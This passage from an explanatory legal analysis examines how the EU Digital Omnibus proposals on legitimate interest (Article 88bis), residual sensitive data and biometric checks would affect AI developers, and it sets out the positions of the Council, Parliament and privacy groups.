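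In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark wrote that no single change was a red line, but that it was "difficult to see any real simplification" for AI with Article 88c gone.

Ireland took over the chair of the Council from Cyprus in July and revived the rule. noyb's *KI* (2026) reported on a leaked Irish proposal in September. The member states' ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on a revised text two weeks later. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), the Council circulated the 179-page text on 22 October as document 14756/26. Article 88c is now called Article 88bis.

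### Would AI processing become lawful automatically?

In its announcement of 23 October, the privacy group noyb argues that under the proposal, processing personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, and AI companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights. The quoted phrase comes from the Council's text, but "automatically" is noyb's word.

Others read the article differently. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, summarises it as allowing the processing of personal data to develop and operate AI based on a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). The balancing test is part of Article 6(1)(f), so it still applies. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis, though a shaky one.

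Cornelißen's reading is stronger, because a rule that lets developers rely on legitimate interest does not mean that all of them pass the balancing test. The GDPR already contains a similar statement in Recital 47, under which direct marketing "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest". In 2023 the CJEU still found that users' rights outweighed Meta's interest in personalised advertising.

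noyb's worry still has some basis. An article carries more weight than a recital, and a regulator facing a well-funded developer might treat Article 88bis as a hint about how the balance should come out. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of European digital rights groups, warned of this effect in the Commission's version, which it thought could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. The scope is also wide, since "operation" could cover almost any product with an AI component. Necessity would then have to do most of the work of keeping unrelated data out.

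The Council also weakened the only safeguard that clearly went beyond current law. It replaced the unconditional right to object with references to Article 21, which contains the ordinary right to object, and Article 24, which sets out the general duty to take appropriate measures. noyb says both articles would apply even without these references, which is correct for a developer that relies on legitimate interest.

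Cornelißen notes that the Council wants the right to object to apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, which could matter in case C. Article 21 does not currently cover processing based on a contract, so an actor who signed a recording contract cannot use it against the studio. If the final text keeps this extension, the actor could object to further training, and the studio would need compelling grounds to continue. The change would affect developers who asked first more than those who scraped.

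### What Britain did instead

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a separate legal basis for "recognised legitimate interests", under which a controller must show that it needs the data but does not have to weigh its interest against the data subject's. The list of recognised interests covers purposes such as national security, emergencies, detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people. AI training is not on the list, although ministers can add purposes by regulation. A British developer must therefore still apply the ordinary three-step test, as it would under Article 88bis.

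The Act may also help some developers because its definition of scientific research includes commercial research. A company in case A could more easily describe its work as research in Britain, but research there on sensitive data without consent must still be in the public interest. The Omnibus has moved in a similar direction. A compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February described research as something that both universities and industry, including small companies, can carry out.

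### Sensitive data left in the training set

Article 9(2)(k) would matter more than Article 88bis, at least in case B. As the law stands, one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under the ban, and the EDPB's draft guidelines avoid that result only by comparing AI developers with search engines. The new exception would replace the comparison with a rule. Cornelißen describes three conditions in the Council's version:

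- The sensitive data may be present only incidentally and as a residue. A developer may not collect them on purpose.
- If the developer finds such data, it must delete them.
- If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The Commission would have excused developers from deletion whenever it took disproportionate effort, so the Council's condition looks stricter.

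Under the proposal, the developer in case B could scrape the open web with filters in place, delete the captioned baptism photographs it finds, and keep the rest. This would answer Korff's objection that collecting sensitive data is already unlawful, even if they are deleted afterwards. But because the duty to delete arises when a developer finds such data, searching thoroughly creates more work than barely looking. Regulators would have to insist on a reasonable search to stop developers from avoiding that work.

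The third condition is harder to meet for a model than for a dataset. Because unlearning is still unreliable, a developer that finds sensitive data in its finished model would usually have to rely on output filters. These filters work only if the developer sells access through an interface, so publishing the parameters is hard to reconcile with a duty to keep the data from third parties. A strict reading of the exception would therefore favour closed models over open ones, which the debate has largely overlooked.

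The exception does not help the developer in case A, who computes face embeddings deliberately. If that counts as processing to identify people, the data are neither incidental nor residual. The Omnibus does not specify whether training a recognition network counts as identification, which is the question the developer most needs answered. In case C, the exception could cover a remark about somebody's illness in the thousands of hours of speech used to train the base model, but it would not cover a speaker embedding made deliberately to copy one voice.

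### Biometric checks under the user's control

The third provision concerns products more than training. The typical example is a phone that unlocks by comparing its owner's face with a template stored on the device. The company would no longer need explicit consent for that comparison, but would still need a legal basis under Article 6. The Council kept the exception in its mandate, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that it comes with new safeguards.

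A customer in case A could use this exception for an office door that compares an employee's face with a template on the employee's own card. The customer could not use it to search a gallery, because the operator controls the gallery, and the developer could not use it to justify the photographs in its training set. The proposal also settles an older dispute by implication. If Article 9 did not cover one-to-one checks, as Bygrave and Tosoni argue, the exception would be unnecessary.

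In case C, the voice check that Alania-2 runs before making a professional clone would qualify only if the speaker controlled the voice data or the comparison software. World's iris check also seems a poor fit, because it compares one person with everyone already registered and the Spanish regulator doubted that users controlled their codes.

### Personal data, access and leaks

The Commission also wanted to amend the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for a company just because somebody else could identify the person. The Council rejected this and kept the existing definition. Part of the idea returns in a new Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them, but become personal again if that party passes them to someone who can. Processors always remain under the GDPR. The article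 largely follows the CJEU's reasoning in *EDPS v SRB* and would help a company that buys coded portraits for case A no more than that judgment does.

Two smaller changes would affect all developers. Companies could more easily refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive, which might make it harder for people to find out whether a dataset includes their face. Companies would also have to report a data breach to the authority only if it is likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. A leak of face templates would presumably still have to be reported.

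### Who wants the change

Industry groups mainly want more legal certainty than the package offers. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026) welcomed the proposal in February but called it "largely an administrative clean-up" that left the rules that determine whether AI businesses are viable mostly unchanged. Some lawyers doubt that the drafting helps. White cites Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, who thinks the Commission's original AI proposals create more problems than they solve.

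noyb's main economic argument is that the rule would benefit the companies that already hold the most data, most of them American. Max Schrems told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game". That overstates the legal effect, for the reasons above. The point about competition is more persuasive, because a right to use data is worth most to whoever has it.

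Governments disagree partly about how the GDPR should work. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out AI in a law meant to apply to any technology. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying their use of real data and to anonymise it. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark pushed for further changes. Germany pushed hardest, and at one point proposed exempting certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether.

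Sources disagree about Germany's vote on 21 October. noyb writes that the Council approved the AI rule with German support, while Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. Cornelißen repeats Rudl's account without independently confirming it. Rudl's account is more specific, but the two may describe different things, because the ambassadors voted on the package as a whole. Germany's reported complaints were about trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, so it probably favoured the AI rule but voted against the package. Austria's public objections, in APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), were also mainly about trade secrets and legal certainty. Of the three, only Estonia had reportedly opposed the AI rule itself.

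### Where Parliament stands

The two members leading Parliament's work on the proposal disagree about it. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, says there can be no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants a "real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

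Their committees' joint draft report appeared on 25 June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that it largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions. Other members then tabled more than 1,500 amendments, by Kaljurand's count. noyb rated 248 of the amendments from Salla's group as weakening privacy.

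Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and can't start negotiating with the Council until then. On 3 December 2026, Pliauškaitė wrote in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the Omnibus was still making its way through the legislative process. Even a quick agreement would probably not cover models trained before the new rules apply, because authorities generally judge processing by the law in force when it took place.
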